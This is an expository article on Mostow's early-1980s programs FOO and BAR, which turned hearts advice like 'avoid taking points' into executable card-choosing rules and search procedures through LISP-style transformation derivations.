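# Turning hearts advice into executable procedures: Mostow's FOO and BAR

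## Hearts, its advice, and the two programs

FOO and BAR are two programs that Jack Mostow, a computer scientist, wrote around 1980 to turn advice about the card game hearts into procedures a computer could run. Advice here means a statement of what to do or aim for, without a procedure for doing it. A newcomer to hearts who hears "avoid taking points" can usually do something sensible with it, but a computer of the time couldn't use it until a programmer had worked out which cards it favoured in which positions and coded the result. Mostow wanted a program to work this out instead. FOO applied general rules to rewrite a piece of advice in small steps, until the result referred only to things a hearts player knows and can do. A person chose which rule to apply at each step. BAR, Mostow's extension of FOO, planned many of these choices.

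Hearts suits the purpose because the game is small. Anyone who knows the rules can understand the advice and check whether the finished procedure matches it.

### The game

In the usual form of hearts, four players receive thirteen cards each. One player leads a card and the others follow in clockwise order. Each must play a card of the suit led if he has one; a player who is void in that suit, meaning he has no cards of it, may play anything. The four cards make up a trick. Whoever played the highest card of the suit led takes the trick and leads the next one. Each heart taken adds one point to a player's score, and the aim is to finish with as few points as possible. Most versions also add a penalty, usually thirteen points, for taking the queen of spades.

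Thomas Ellman's survey of machine learning programs, *Explanation-Based Learning* (1987), gives an example of how the rules work together. The leader has played the ten of spades. The next player, who has no spades, has thrown the queen of hearts, so the trick now carries a point. The third player holds the ace, eight and four of spades and must play one of them. The ace would take the trick and the point. The eight and the four are both safe because the ten beats them, and the eight is better because it gets rid of the higher card.

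This player's decision is easy because the point and the card that will beat his eight are both on the table. The player who led the ten could not see the other hands, so he did not know that someone was void in spades or who held the ace. Much of the difficulty in hearts arises because most decisions depend on cards the player cannot see.

A player who takes every penalty card in the deal has "shot the moon". He escapes the penalty, and in most versions his opponents bear it instead. A player attempting this tries to take points rather than avoid them.

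Mostow's variant of hearts differed a little from the usual game. Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, returned to his hearts advice about two decades later and followed the rules in his thesis. The rules include three players, shooting the moon, and a special rule for the jack of diamonds, which players normally want to win because it takes points off their score. They leave out the passing of cards, which in many versions lets each player know where a few cards are by handing them to a neighbour before play starts.

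### Operational advice

A hearts player can follow the instruction "play your lowest club" directly if he has a club and the rules let him play it. He can't follow "avoid taking points" in the same way. As Ellman notes, the rules do not let a player refuse the cards in a trick he has won. He can only choose a card from his hand, and the advice does not mention his hand.

Advice is operational when the player can evaluate it or carry it out with the information and actions available to him. "Avoid taking points" is not operational because it does not correspond to an action the player can take. Other advice requires information the player lacks, such as Ellman's example, "don't lead a card of a suit in which an opponent is void". The player can lead another suit, but he does not generally know which suits his opponents are void in. He could follow the same advice if everyone played with their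 cards face up, so whether advice is operational depends on who has to follow it and what that player can see.

Operationalization converts well-defined advice that a player cannot directly carry out into a procedure that the player can run. The definition goes back to Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), who wrote in *Operationalizing Heuristics* of turning "well-defined but non-effective expressions" into executable ones. The advice "avoid taking points" is well defined, since anyone at the table can tell after a trick whether a player took points in it, but it is not operational, because the player has to choose a card before the trick is over. Operationalization in this sense does not deal with vague advice, such as "play with confidence".

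Dietterich and Bennett's *Varieties of Operationality* traces the word to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that nobody knows the meaning of a theoretical term without a procedure for identifying instances of it. By this account, when Hayes-Roth and Mostow brought the word into machine learning, it covered three separable requirements: the player could execute the converted advice, he could do so efficiently, and the result at least approximately achieved the original aim. Only the first corresponds to Bridgman's use. The third is especially important in hearts, because a procedure can be executable and still miss some of what the adviser wanted.

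Dietterich and Bennett also raise a puzzle about an agent that receives a goal it cannot carry out, converts it into a form it can carry out, and then does so. The agent seems to have been able to achieve the goal all along, which would mean the goal was operational from the start. They answer by separating the agent that converts the goal from the agent that acts on it. This separation is clear for FOO, because the program and the person guiding it convert the goal away from the table and in their own time. The player who gets the result has to pick a card during the game, perhaps within seconds.

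### Transformation rules

FOO did its converting with transformation rules. A transformation rule is a general rule that replaces one expression with another. The simplest kind replaces a term with its definition, a step known as unfolding. Given the definition "a cousin is a child of a parent's sibling", unfolding turns the first of these lines into the second:

```
Invite Ana's cousins.
Invite the children of Ana's parents' siblings.
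```

The second line is longer and clumsier, but someone with a list of parents, siblings and children can act on it. The rule contains nothing about families, and would work as well on a term from tax law if someone supplied the definition. FOO's knowledge was divided in the same way. According to Ellman, its transformation rules were independent of any domain, and separate domain definitions gave the meaning of hearts terms such as "trick", "void" and "point card". Mostow tested the programs mainly on hearts, with some tests in music composition.

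Unfolding preserves the meaning of an expression, but some of the other rules change it. For example, someone who cannot see the future cannot follow the advice "take an umbrella if it is going to rain". They can follow "take an umbrella if it may rain", though they will carry an umbrella on some dry days. FOO had a rule that made this kind of substitution. It replaced a condition with the statement that the condition is possible, which counts as true unless the player knows the condition to be false. The full sequence of rule applications that turns the encoded advice into the finished procedure is called a derivation, and it may mix steps that preserve the meaning with steps that only approximate it.

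### From the RAND project to BAR

Ellman traces research on programs that take advice, such as FOO, to the "advice taker" that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1958. Few people tried to build one until the late 1970s, when expert systems gave them a practical reason. An expert system imitates a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. To get the specialist's knowledge into the system, a programmer usually had to question the specialist and write out the answers as detailed rules.

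At the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and Mostow spent two years working on ways for a machine to share this work. Mostow and Hayes-Roth described the approach in two 1979 publications, the RAND note *Machine-aided heuristic programming* and a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A person would describe the task in ordinary language, give advice on how to perform it, and define the concepts used in the advice. Working interactively, the system would translate these into an internal representation, make the advice operational, combine the pieces of advice, and apply them to the task. The builder of an expert program could then explain the job much as he would to a colleague and leave the detailed programming to the machine.

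The group did not expect the first version of a program to be right. In the method described in the project's main report, *Knowledge acquisition, knowledge programming, and knowledge refinement* (Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow, May 1980), a person first supplied enough concepts, constraints and rules of thumb for some minimal level of performance. The machine's knowledge was then meant to improve in response to experience. Another RAND publication, *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, describes the same cycle, in which advice becomes behaviour, the behaviour has unexpected or unwelcome results, and these prompt a search for the bugs responsible.

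FOO implemented the stage of this plan that makes advice operational. In their 1979 paper, Mostow and Hayes-Roth wrote that a system to operationalize hearts advice was under construction. The finished program was called FOO, for "First Operational Operationalizer", and Mostow described it in his 1981 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Mechanical Transformation of Task Heuristics into Operational Procedures*. A chapter in the book *Machine Learning* followed in 1983.

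FOO left out several parts of the plan. It did not read English, so a person first had to convert each piece of advice into a clause in the programming language LISP, according to the Cardiff University lecture notes *Example Learning System*. FOO also did not integrate pieces of advice with each other. The thesis derives operational versions of eleven pieces, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found nothing there about how to combine them or what to do when two recommend different cards. They also knew of no program that had used the results to play hearts. FOO did not learn from play, since neither it nor BAR looked at examples.

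Other researchers were working on some of the missing parts. In the same 1983 book, Hayes-Roth discusses how a system might correct errors in its knowledge, and Norman Haas and Gary Hendrix describe a program that learns new concepts by talking with a user in natural language.

By the summer of 1983, Mostow had moved to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California. BAR dates from that year. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983) presents it as an interactive system that looks for promising sequences of transformations and lets the user choose among alternative plans. This addressed the heaviest burden on FOO's user, but the advice still had to be encoded beforehand.

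### Learning or programming?

Mostow's work was hard to classify because most machine learning research, then as now, started from examples, while his program took in a sentence and some definitions and rewrote them. The editors of *Machine Learning* put his chapter in the part on learning from instruction.

Mostow wrote his *Report on Machine Learning Workshop [Abridged]* in 1983, after a workshop at the University of Illinois's Allerton House. He sorted the 33 papers under analogy, knowledge transformation and induction, and arranged the three as the sides of a triangle. Induction goes from examples to generalizations. Analogy goes from examples directly to solutions for particular cases. Knowledge transformation, which he also calls compilation, goes from generalizations to specialized solutions, as FOO does when it turns "avoid taking points" into a rule for choosing a card. Mostow called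 his sorting of the papers rather arbitrary and said the distinctions break down under close examination. His example was LEX2, a program that acquires rules of thumb for solving integrals. It can be described as inducing them from examples with the help of a definition of a good rule, or as compiling the definition with the help of examples.

In his *Review of Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig remarks that the work in Mostow's chapter "can be thought of as an exercise in automatic programming", although Mostow had not presented it that way. Automatic programming means getting a computer to write a program from a description of what the program should do. The term fairly describes FOO, which started from a statement of an aim and ended with a LISP procedure. Ellman sees a strong resemblance between Mostow's work and Robert Balzer's "transformational implementation", a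 method that refines a specification step by step into a running program.

The resemblance is limited because Balzer's transformations preserve correctness, so a program derived with them does what the specification demands. FOO could not guarantee this for "avoid taking points", because a player often cannot tell whether a card will win the trick. The procedure it produced was to play a low card in certain situations, although a low card sometimes wins the trick.

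## From "avoid taking points" to a rule for choosing a card

### Encoding the advice

Before FOO could apply any rules, a person had to turn the English sentence "avoid taking points" into an expression that the program could rewrite:

```
(avoid (take-points me) (trick))
```

Cardiff University's *Automated Advice Taking* treats this translation as a separate stage, called "interpret", before the operationalizing stage. The notation follows LISP, with each expression in parentheses. The first word names a concept or an operation, and the remaining words are what it applies to. So `(take-points me)` stands for the event in which the player "me" takes points. Ellman reads the whole line as an instruction to avoid that event during the current trick.

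Mostow and Hayes-Roth describe the language as typed and applicative. In a typed language, every expression has a type, such as player, card or event, and each operation accepts only certain types. In an applicative language, larger expressions are built only by applying operations to smaller ones, and no instruction changes a variable's value partway through. This makes rewriting easier, because a rule can replace a term with its definition without checking what the program did earlier.

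The person also had to supply the domain definitions. Ellman reproduces several from Mostow's 1983 account of FOO, including these:

```
avoid = (lambda (e s) (achieve (not (during s e))))

trick = (lambda ()
          (scenario
            (each p (players) (play-card p))
            (take-trick (trick-winner))))

point-cards = (lambda () (set-of c (cards) (has-points c)))
```

The word `lambda` introduces a definition, and the letters in the parentheses after it are placeholders. To avoid an event `e` in a scenario `s` is to ensure that `e` does not happen during `s`. A trick is a scenario in which each player plays a card and then the winner takes the trick. The point cards are the cards that have points.

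The English sentence doesn't specify a player or a stretch of play, but the definition of `avoid` has a place for each, so the person encoding it had to choose, and used `(trick)` for the stretch of play. Someone who gives this advice at a card table probably means the whole hand, since the final score is what counts. The two readings can lead to different choices of card. A player might be glad to win a spade trick with his king, even with one heart in it, because keeping the king could later make him take the queen of spades, which is worth thirteen points. Under the encoded advice, winning that trick is a failure. Every later step started from the encoded line, so none could take the rest of the hand into account.

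The encoding also represents only whether a player takes points, not how many, so a trick with one heart and a trick with the queen of spades and three hearts count as equally bad.

### Unfolding "avoid" and "trick"

The rest of the work was to turn this line into one about the card the player is about to choose. Ellman and *Example Learning System* each print only some of the intermediate expressions. Appendix D of Mostow's thesis has the derivations, which could run to more than 100 rule applications. The lines marked "reconstructed" below fill the gaps, based on the definitions and the rules of hearts. Mostow's own lines may differ in wording and order.

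Ellman gives the unfolding rule in a general form. Suppose the definition of a concept F is `(lambda (x1 ... xN) e)`. Wherever `(F e1 ... eN)` occurs, the rule replaces it with `e`, after substituting `e1 ... eN` for the placeholders `x1 ... xN`. With `avoid` as F, the event `(take-points me)` goes in for `e` and `(trick)` goes in for `s`:

```
; reconstructed
(achieve (not (during (trick) (take-points me))))
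```

In English, this means "Bring it about that I do not take points during the trick." It is hardly different from the advice and no more useful to a player choosing a card, but it now expresses the goal as a condition to make true, which the remaining rules can work on.

The next step unfolds `trick`:

```
(achieve (not (during
                (scenario
                  (each p1 (players) (play-card p1))  ; step 1 of the trick
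                  (take-trick (trick-winner)))        ; step 2 of the trick
                (take-points me))))                   ; the event to avoid
```

This means "Bring it about that I do not take points while each player plays a card and the winner then takes the trick." The placeholder `p` has been renamed `p1` to avoid a clash with any other `p` in the expression, which doesn't change the meaning. *Example Learning System* points out that the advice still depends on the outcome of the trick. But the two steps of the trick are now explicit, so a rule can deal with them one at a time.

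### Ruling out a case

Case analysis splits an expression into the different ways it could come about. An event that happens during a scenario with two steps happens during the first step or during the second:

```
; reconstructed
(achieve (not (or
    (during (each p1 (players) (play-card p1)) (take-points me))
    (during (take-trick (trick-winner)) (take-points me)))))
```

Anyone who has played hearts can strike out the first case, since nobody takes any cards until everyone has played. FOO had no experience of the game and had to get this result from the definitions. Ellman's list of the transformations used in this part of the derivation includes one called "intersection search". He does not explain it, but this is where it fits best: as a search through the definitions of two events for some smaller event that they share. Playing a card puts a card on the table. Taking points means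 taking a card. If the search finds nothing in common between them, the player cannot take points while people are playing their cards, and the first case drops out:

```
; reconstructed
(achieve (not (during (take-trick (trick-winner)) (take-points me))))
```

The advice is now "Bring it about that I do not take points when the winner takes the trick." The player risks taking points only at that moment, but still does not know who will win the trick.

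Splitting the expression into two cases preserves its meaning, and so does deleting the first case if the definitions are complete. Suppose a household adds a rule that gives a player one point for playing a heart on the first trick, but the person supplying the definitions forgets to include it. A search of the definitions would still find no connection between playing a card and taking points, so FOO would delete a case in which the player could take points.

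### Unfolding "take-points"

The second case still has two different concepts in it, taking a trick and taking points. Ellman does not print definitions for these, but the next expression in *Example Learning System* shows roughly what they must have been:

```
; reconstructed
take-points = (lambda (p) (exists c (point-cards) (take p c)))
take-trick  = (lambda (p) (each c (cards-played) (take p c)))
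```

A player takes points if there is some point card that he takes. He takes a trick by taking each of the cards played. *Example Learning System* mentions unfolding only `take-points`, but `take-trick` has disappeared from its next line as well, so FOO must have unfolded both:

```
(achieve (not (exists c1 (cards-played)             ; any card in the trick
                (exists c2 (point-cards)              ; any card with points
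                  (during (take (trick-winner) c1)    ; what the winner does
                          (take me c2))))))           ; what I do
```

This is the least readable line in the derivation. It means "Bring it about that there is no played card `c1` and no point card `c2` such that I take `c2` while the winner is taking `c1`." The `each` in the definition of `take-trick` becomes `exists` because the winner takes the cards in a series of small events, and something happens during the series if it happens during at least one of those events.

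The player is no closer to evaluating the advice, which now refers to the winner of an unfinished trick and to cards that other players have yet to choose. The step describes both events as somebody taking a card, so that a rule can compare them directly.

### Partial matching

Partial matching compares two similar expressions to find the conditions under which they would be the same. Here the two expressions are:

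```
(take (trick-winner) c1)
(take me             c2)
```

They begin with the same word and differ in the other two places. They describe the same event if the trick winner is me and the two cards are the same card. FOO could therefore replace the whole `during` expression with those two conditions:

```
; reconstructed
(achieve (not (exists c1 (cards-played)
                (exists c2 (point-cards)
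                  (and (= (trick-winner) me)
                       (= c1 c2))))))
```

*Example Learning System* fairly describes the result of the match as a hypothesis. The match finds one way for me to take a point card while the winner is taking a card, which is to be the winner, but it does not establish that this is the only way. This could matter because the expression is inside a `not`. If the winner of a trick had to hand one of its cards to the player on his left, a player could follow the rewritten advice, never win a trick with points in it, and still collect points from his neighbour. The step preserves the meaning of the advice in hearts because only the winner takes cards, but matching the two expressions does not establish this fact about the game.

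Some simplification follows. If some played card is the same as some point card, then the cards played include a point card, and a single condition can replace the two variables. The condition about the winner mentions neither card, so it can stand by itself. The result is:

```
(achieve (not (and (have-points (cards-played))
                   (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

In plain English this is "do not win a trick that has points". (Ellman's printed version has a misplaced parenthesis that runs the two conditions together.) A person who knows hearts would offer this paraphrase at once, but FOO derived it in many steps from a definition of "avoid", a description of how a trick goes, and general rules for rewriting expressions.

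If we accept the definitions, the advice has kept its meaning so far. Anyone judging a finished trick would reach the same verdict with this line as with the first. But a player choosing a card generally can't tell who will win the trick, and unless a point card is already on the table, he may not know whether the trick will have points.

### From the winner to the player's own card

Both sources skip the lines between this expression and the finished rule. The rules of hearts allow a reconstruction. The first step is a matter of logic. "Not both A and B" means the same as "if A, then not B", so the advice can become a conditional, with the arrow `=>` standing for "if ... then":

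```
; reconstructed
(achieve (=> (have-points (cards-played))
             (not (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

"If the trick has points, I should not be its winner." The player does not choose the winner, so the next step has to replace that term with something about his card. By the rules of the game, I win only if my card is in the suit led and nobody has played a higher card of that suit. Unfolding `trick-winner` and rearranging gives something like this:

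```
; reconstructed
(achieve (=> (and (in-suit-led (card-of me))
                  (trick-has-points))
             (not (highest-in-suit-led (card-of me)))))
```

The advice becomes "If I play a card of the suit led and the trick has points, my card should not be the highest of that suit." It now refers to `(card-of me)`, which the player controls.

Ellman says that the derivation made the advice more specialized, because the original is worded as if it applied to any situation and the finished rule applies only when the player follows suit. The wording is narrower, but the restriction loses none of the encoded advice. A player who plays a card of another suit cannot win the trick, so he cannot take points in it, whichever card he chooses. Advice on what to discard would still be useful, since this is his chance to get rid of the queen of spades, but the encoded advice covered only the current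 trick.

The reconstructed line is still exact. What stands in the player's way is that two of its terms depend on cards he has not seen: whether the trick will have points and whether someone will beat his card. No amount of unfolding can remove that difficulty. The remaining steps substitute conditions that the player can check, and these do change the meaning:

```
(achieve (=> (and (in-suit-led (card-of me))        ; first condition
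                  (possible (trick-has-points)))    ; second condition
             (low (card-of me))))                   ; what to play
```

The finished rule is "If I follow suit and the trick may have points, play a low card." *Example Learning System* misprints the arrow as `>=`, which normally means "greater than or equal to". Ellman's version has the arrow the right way round.

The first substitution comes from the rule that replaces a condition with the statement that it is possible. The origin of `low` is less clear. FOO may have used another approximation rule that Ellman prints, which replaces a condition with the statement that its probability is high. Applying that rule to the reconstructed line would give the player the aim of making it highly probable that someone beats his card. Playing low serves that aim because more cards can beat a lower card.

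### What the approximations change

Putting `possible` in front of `(trick-has-points)` makes the rule apply more often. This approximate version covers every trick in which the player can't rule out points, not just those that turn out to have them.

Suppose the leader plays a club early in the hand, and the second player holds the ace and the three of clubs. There are no point cards on the table, but two players still have to play, and either of them might be void in clubs and throw a heart. The second player can't rule this out, so the rule applies and he plays the three. Most players have clubs this early, so he could probably have got rid of his ace without taking any points, and he may regret keeping it.

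The approximation makes no difference for the last player, because he can see the other three cards and knows which of his own have points. If the trick has no points so far and he has a club to play, the rule allows him to play his ace.

The effect of `possible` also depends on how well the player keeps track of the game. Once all the hearts and the queen of spades have been played, a player who has kept count knows that no more points can appear, so the rule stops applying to him. Without that count, he would keep playing low cards unnecessarily.

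FOO's user could have chosen the rule about high probability for this condition too. The result would have applied only when the trick was likely to have points, so the second player could have got rid of his ace in the early club trick. But it would have required estimating how likely the other players were to be void, and now and then the ace would have won a trick containing a heart.

The substitution of `low` for the requirement that the card lose the trick is looser, because a low card can win. Suppose the leader plays the three of hearts, the second player has no hearts and throws a club, and the third player holds the four, the ten and the king of hearts. The third player follows the rule by playing the four, which beats the three and takes the trick if the last player has no higher heart. A high card can also lose, as a king does when someone plays the ace.

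Still, the four was his best chance of losing the trick. If the other players would play the same cards whatever he did, a lower card of the suit can never win where a higher one would have lost. So if `low` means the lowest card he has in the suit, playing it gives a player who must follow suit at least as good a chance as any other choice of avoiding points in the current trick. Substituting `possible` doesn't reduce that chance. It leads him to play low in some tricks that turn out to have no points, but doing so adds no points to his score in those tricks.

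This hurts him later in the hand, when he still holds the ace of clubs or the king of hearts and has fewer chances to get rid of it. Ellman describes the derivation as giving up some generality and accuracy to make the advice operational, and in form it does. But the finished rule is mediocre hearts advice mostly because a person wrote `(trick)` in the first line. The approximations are fairly good for the goal that person encoded.

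Ellman's gloss limits the rule to players who follow suit, by which he means playing a card of the same suit as the leader's card. The leader's own card fits that description. If FOO's `in-suit-led` worked the same way, the rule also applied to the leader, who would have to play low whenever the trick might have points. This is reasonable, but the leader also has to choose a suit, and the rule does not help with that.

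### The rule at the table

In the fifth trick of a four-player game, for example, the leader has played the seven of hearts and the second player the jack. The third player has nine cards left, including the four, ten and king of hearts.

To apply the rule, he tests its two conditions. He has hearts, so he must play one, and it will be in the suit led. The trick may have points because it already has two, for the seven and the jack. Both conditions hold, so he must choose a card that makes `(low (card-of me))` true.

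His king would win unless the last player played the ace. If it won, he would take at least three points, counting the king. If the last player had no hearts and threw the queen of spades, the total would be sixteen under the usual scoring. The four and the ten are certain to lose, because the jack is already on the table.

Nobody would call the king a low card, and nobody would deny that the four is one. The ten is harder. It ranks ninth of the thirteen cards in the suit, counting up from the two, but it is far enough below the jack to be safe. The finished rule has no threshold that would settle the matter, and different ways of supplying one give different answers:

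| How the player chooses | Hearts he may play |
|---|---|
| The lowest card he can legally play | 4 |
| Any card ranked below the middle of the suit, the eight | 4 |
| Any card below the highest in the trick so far (Fürnkranz and colleagues) | 4 or 10 |
| The highest card that is certain to lose (Ellman) | 10 |

A person can follow the rule despite this vagueness, but a program needs a definite test or an ordering of the cards. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who built a program to use Mostow's advice, say the low-card rule applies when the trick has points and selects cards lower than the current highest card. They present their wording as an intuitive paraphrase, so the threshold may be theirs and not Mostow's. They also write "has points" where the derived rule has "may have points", so their version, taken literally, would not apply to the second player in the early club trick.

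Their threshold has its own drawback, which is that sometimes no legal card falls below it. In the trick that began with the three of hearts, the third player had no heart lower than the three, so a rule to play below the current highest card gives him no card to play. Under the vaguer instruction to play low, he would still play the four, which is the right card for the current trick.

The last row of the table comes from Ellman, who imagines a student watching a teacher play. Someone has led the eight of hearts, and the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two, plays the seven. The student infers that the teacher wanted to lose the trick, and that, other things being equal, it is better to get rid of a high card than a low one, because high cards tend to win later tricks. From this the student derives a general rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card that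 is guaranteed to lose.

For the player with the four, the ten and the king, this rule selects the ten, which is probably the better play. The four and the ten are equally safe in the current trick, but they leave him with different cards for the next one. If he plays the four, he keeps the ten and the king. The jack has gone and he holds the king, so only the queen and the ace could beat his ten, and he stands a good chance of winning the next heart trick. If he plays the ten, he keeps the four, which will lose to almost any heart that someone leads.

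The student's rule is better here because its explanation takes account of future tricks, which FOO's starting expression leaves out. The student's rule also requires a card that is certain to lose, and with the jack on the table the player can see that he has two. When he has no such card, the student's rule doesn't select anything, but he can still follow FOO's rule and play low.

Mostow derived a second procedure from the same encoded advice. It searches through the ways the trick could go, so it does not have to rely on the word "low".

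## The same advice as a search through possible tricks

The third player in the last example holds the four, ten and king of hearts, with a seven and a jack already on the table. For each of his cards, he can go through the cards that the last player might add and see whether he would take points, without having to decide which of his cards count as low. A program can do the same by heuristic search, which generates possible courses of play step by step and uses rules of thumb to discard some or choose which to examine first.

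Mostow used FOO to derive a search of this kind from the same advice, `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`, that had led to the low-card rule. His account of it, "Machine Transformation of Advice Into a Heuristic Search Procedure", appeared in *Machine Learning* (Michalski, Carbonell and Mitchell, 1983). In *Brainstormer*, a paper about a planning program that takes advice as proverbs, Jones (1990) treats FOO as a kind of compiler for a very high-level language. Jones points out that no problem solver existed before the advice came in. FOO built a complete one, using the advice as its specification.

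### Filling in the schema

A search for a safe card and a search for a route across a city both start from some situation, extend it one step at a time, and test the result. FOO represented this shared outline as a schema, a general description of heuristic search with blanks in it. To get a working procedure, FOO had to fill the blanks with expressions from the advice and the domain definitions.

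The advice fits the schema because a trick is a series of choices. The low-card derivation discarded the part of the trick in which the players choose their cards, but the search needs that part because it describes how to generate a trick.

The table below reconstructs the filled-in schema from the definitions and the rules of hearts. Mostow's own names for the blanks may differ.

| Blank in the schema | What fills it for "avoid taking points in this trick" |
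|---|---|
| State | The cards in the trick so far, in order of play |
| Starting state | The cards on the table when the player's turn comes |
| Step | The next player adds a card |
| Choices at each step | For the player, his legal cards; for an opponent, any card he might hold and could legally play |
| Test of a finished trick | The player has not taken points |
| What to prune | Nothing, in the first version |
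| What to try first | No preference, in the first version |

Only the test comes from the advice itself. The definition of a trick supplies the states and steps, and the rules about following suit supply the choices. The last two rows, which make the search heuristic, can start empty. A search without them still gives the right answer, though it may take much longer.

The player controls only his own card in a trick, so he needs one that avoids points whatever the others play. Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase Mostow's procedure as a search for cards that will "definitely avoid taking points" in the current trick. A card is therefore acceptable only if every trick that could follow from it passes the test. If one good outcome were enough, the king of hearts would be acceptable, because the last player might play the ace.

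### Seventy-five tricks

For the third player, the first version of the procedure amounts to this:

```
; reconstructed, in plain pseudocode
for each legal card c in my hand:
    for each card r that the last player might play:
        complete the trick with c and r
        if I take points in that trick, strike out c
return the cards that remain
```

The hand illustrates how much work this involves, though it is not one of Mostow's test cases. In the fifth trick of a four-player game, the player has seen the sixteen cards of the first four tricks, the two on the table and the nine he holds, which leaves 25 unseen. Any of these could be the last player's reply, except cards of a suit that earlier play has shown he lacks. With three legal cards and up to 25 replies to each, the procedure generates as many as 75 completed tricks.

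All 75 tricks contain points, because the seven and the jack are both hearts, so the result depends only on who wins. The player loses all 25 tricks in which he plays the four and all 25 in which he plays the ten. If the ace is still out, he wins 24 of the 25 in which he plays the king. The procedure eliminates the king and returns the four and the ten.

These counts are not probabilities. One reply in 25 keeps the king from winning the trick, but the last player would be unlikely to play his ace on a trick full of hearts if he had a lower card in the suit. The procedure doesn't need to estimate how likely that reply is, since a single bad outcome is enough to rule out a card.

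Most of the work is unnecessary. The jack already beats the four, so the four cannot win whatever the last player does, yet the procedure builds 25 tricks to establish this and another 25 for the ten.

The waste grows with the number of players who have yet to play. A player who leads to the fifth trick with nine cards must consider three replies from 27 unseen cards. The same method could generate 9 × 27 × 26 × 25 = 157,950 tricks. In Mostow's three-player variant, the third player completes the trick, so with three legal cards he would have only three tricks to check.

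### Moving conditions from the test to the generator

FOO could keep transforming the procedure after filling in the schema. Its later rules moved conditions from the test at the end into the part that generates the tricks. Dietterich and Bennett, in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, call this test incorporation and cite Mostow's 1983 work as an example of a system that uses it to improve a heuristic search.

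Suppose a program generates every candidate in some set G and keeps those that satisfy two conditions, A and B. Test incorporation replaces the first of these lines with the second:

```
generate each x in G;                      keep x if A(x) and B(x)
generate each x in G that satisfies A;     keep x if B(x)
```

Both lines keep the same candidates. The second saves work if the program can produce the candidates that satisfy A without producing the rest first.

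Dietterich and Bennett illustrate this with a program that looks for pairs of full brothers in a family database. The crudest version generates every combination of four people, then tests whether the first two are different males and the other two are different people who are each a parent of both males. If the database holds 100 people, the program must test 100 million combinations.

If the database can list males directly, the program can take the first brother from that list, which halves the number of combinations. If the database can also look up a person's parents, the program can take the two parents from the first brother's entry instead of trying everybody. Nobody has more than two parents, so at most 50 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 combinations remain. Dietterich and Bennett continue until the program looks for the second brother only among the children of one of those parents. The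 test then only has to check that the second brother is male, is a child of the other parent, and is not the same person as the first.

They describe each incorporation as three steps. A person or program identifies a part of the test that could move, identifies the part of the generator that could take it, and makes the change.

The hearts procedure above already includes one such change, since it considers only legal cards. A cruder procedure would try all nine cards in the player's hand, generate as many as 225 tricks, and then reject those in which he failed to follow suit. Putting the rule about following suit into the generator reduces the maximum to 75.

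The next change needs some preparation, because the condition "I do not take points" doesn't mention ranks or suits. Unfolding the terms for taking points and winning a trick, much as in the low-card derivation, produces a condition about particular cards. All the completed tricks in this example have points, so a card is safe if it never wins:

```
; reconstructed, for the hand above
c is safe if, for every possible reply r:
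    the seven beats c,  or  the jack beats c,  or  r beats c
```

The first two comparisons do not involve `r`, so the procedure can make them as soon as it has picked `c`, before it generates any replies. When the jack beats `c`, the whole condition is true for every reply, and the procedure can accept the card immediately. It accepts the four and the ten this way, so it only has to build the king's 25 tricks.

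It can avoid those as well. Neither the seven nor the jack beats the king, so the king is safe only if every possible reply beats it. The last player might reply with a low heart, or with a club if he has no hearts, and neither would beat it. The same reasoning applies to any card that nothing on the table beats. Since the jack is higher than the seven, one comparison for each card is enough:

```
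; reconstructed
for each legal card c in my hand:
    if the jack beats c, keep c
return the cards I have kept
```

The player makes three comparisons, keeps the four and the ten, and completes no tricks at all.

| Version of the procedure | Completed tricks, at most |
|---|---|
| Try every card in the hand and test whether it was legal | 225 |
| Try only legal cards | 75 |
| Compare each card with the jack before generating replies | 25 |
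| Reject any card that the jack does not beat | 0 |

Considering 75 tricks instead of none would add almost nothing to a computer's running time, but other problems have far more candidates. Dietterich and Bennett mention DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. Given only a chemical formula, its generator typically produced millions of possible structures. They attribute the program's success to the constraints it extracted from a mass spectrum, a laboratory measurement of the substance, and used to restrict the generator.

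### What the refinement requires

All of this depends on FOO's definitions, which spelled out what it means to win a trick, so the rules could break that condition into parts. It wouldn't work if FOO could only look at a finished trick and be told "points" or "no points". Dietterich and Bennett compare that situation to a combination safe. Someone who doesn't know the combination has to try the possibilities one by one, because a wrong attempt doesn't show which part was wrong.

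The generator also has to be split into steps, and the order in which it produces the cards matters. The comparison with the jack can come before the last player's reply because the jack was already on the table. If the player had been second instead of third, with only the seven in front of him, the same reasoning would have had him compare his cards with the seven, and only his four would have passed. The ten might still have been safe, but he couldn't have been certain of that before the jack appeared.

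FOO therefore could not include the jack when it derived the procedure. It could only include a general condition, such as "the highest card of the suit led so far", and leave the player to look at the table. Dietterich and Bennett similarly distinguish between incorporating information while a program is being written and incorporating it while the program runs. In their example, one person guesses a number from 1 to 100 and another answers "too high" or "too low". The guesser's method can't include the answers beforehand, but it can include a range of possible numbers that narrows with each answer. In the hearts example, the range of safe hearts widens when the second player plays the jack.

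Some improvements also depend on facts that the test does not contain. The brothers program tests whether two people share two parents, but nothing in that test implies that a person has only two. Someone has to add this fact before the program can stop looking once it has found both parents. Similarly, rejecting the king without building any tricks assumes that the last player's unseen cards might include one that does not beat it. This is almost always true, but if the player had worked out that the last player must play the ace, the king would be safe as well. The search through all the replies would find this if it used that information, while the shorter version would reject the king.

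The faster procedure is harder to adapt. Dietterich and Bennett note that a separate test makes a program easy to change, because a new test can select different solutions from the same candidates. Suppose the third player decides to shoot the moon and wants to take the points. In the first version, he can reverse the test and look for a card that wins all 25 of its tricks. He would find none, since the ace beats the king, but he would see that the king wins 24. The refined version can't do this, because it only produces cards that lose. He would have to return to the earlier version and refine it again for the new aim.

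Dietterich and Bennett warn that a program can spend more time refining a procedure than the refinement saves. FOO did not have this problem during a game because it derived the whole procedure beforehand, though that took effort from the person who guided the derivation.

### Two procedures for one piece of advice

For the third player, the two derivations produce nearly the same procedure. The refined search keeps the hearts lower than the jack, as does the low-card rule in Fürnkranz and colleagues' wording, and both need one comparison per card. The second derivation here gives a definite meaning to "low", which the first left vague.

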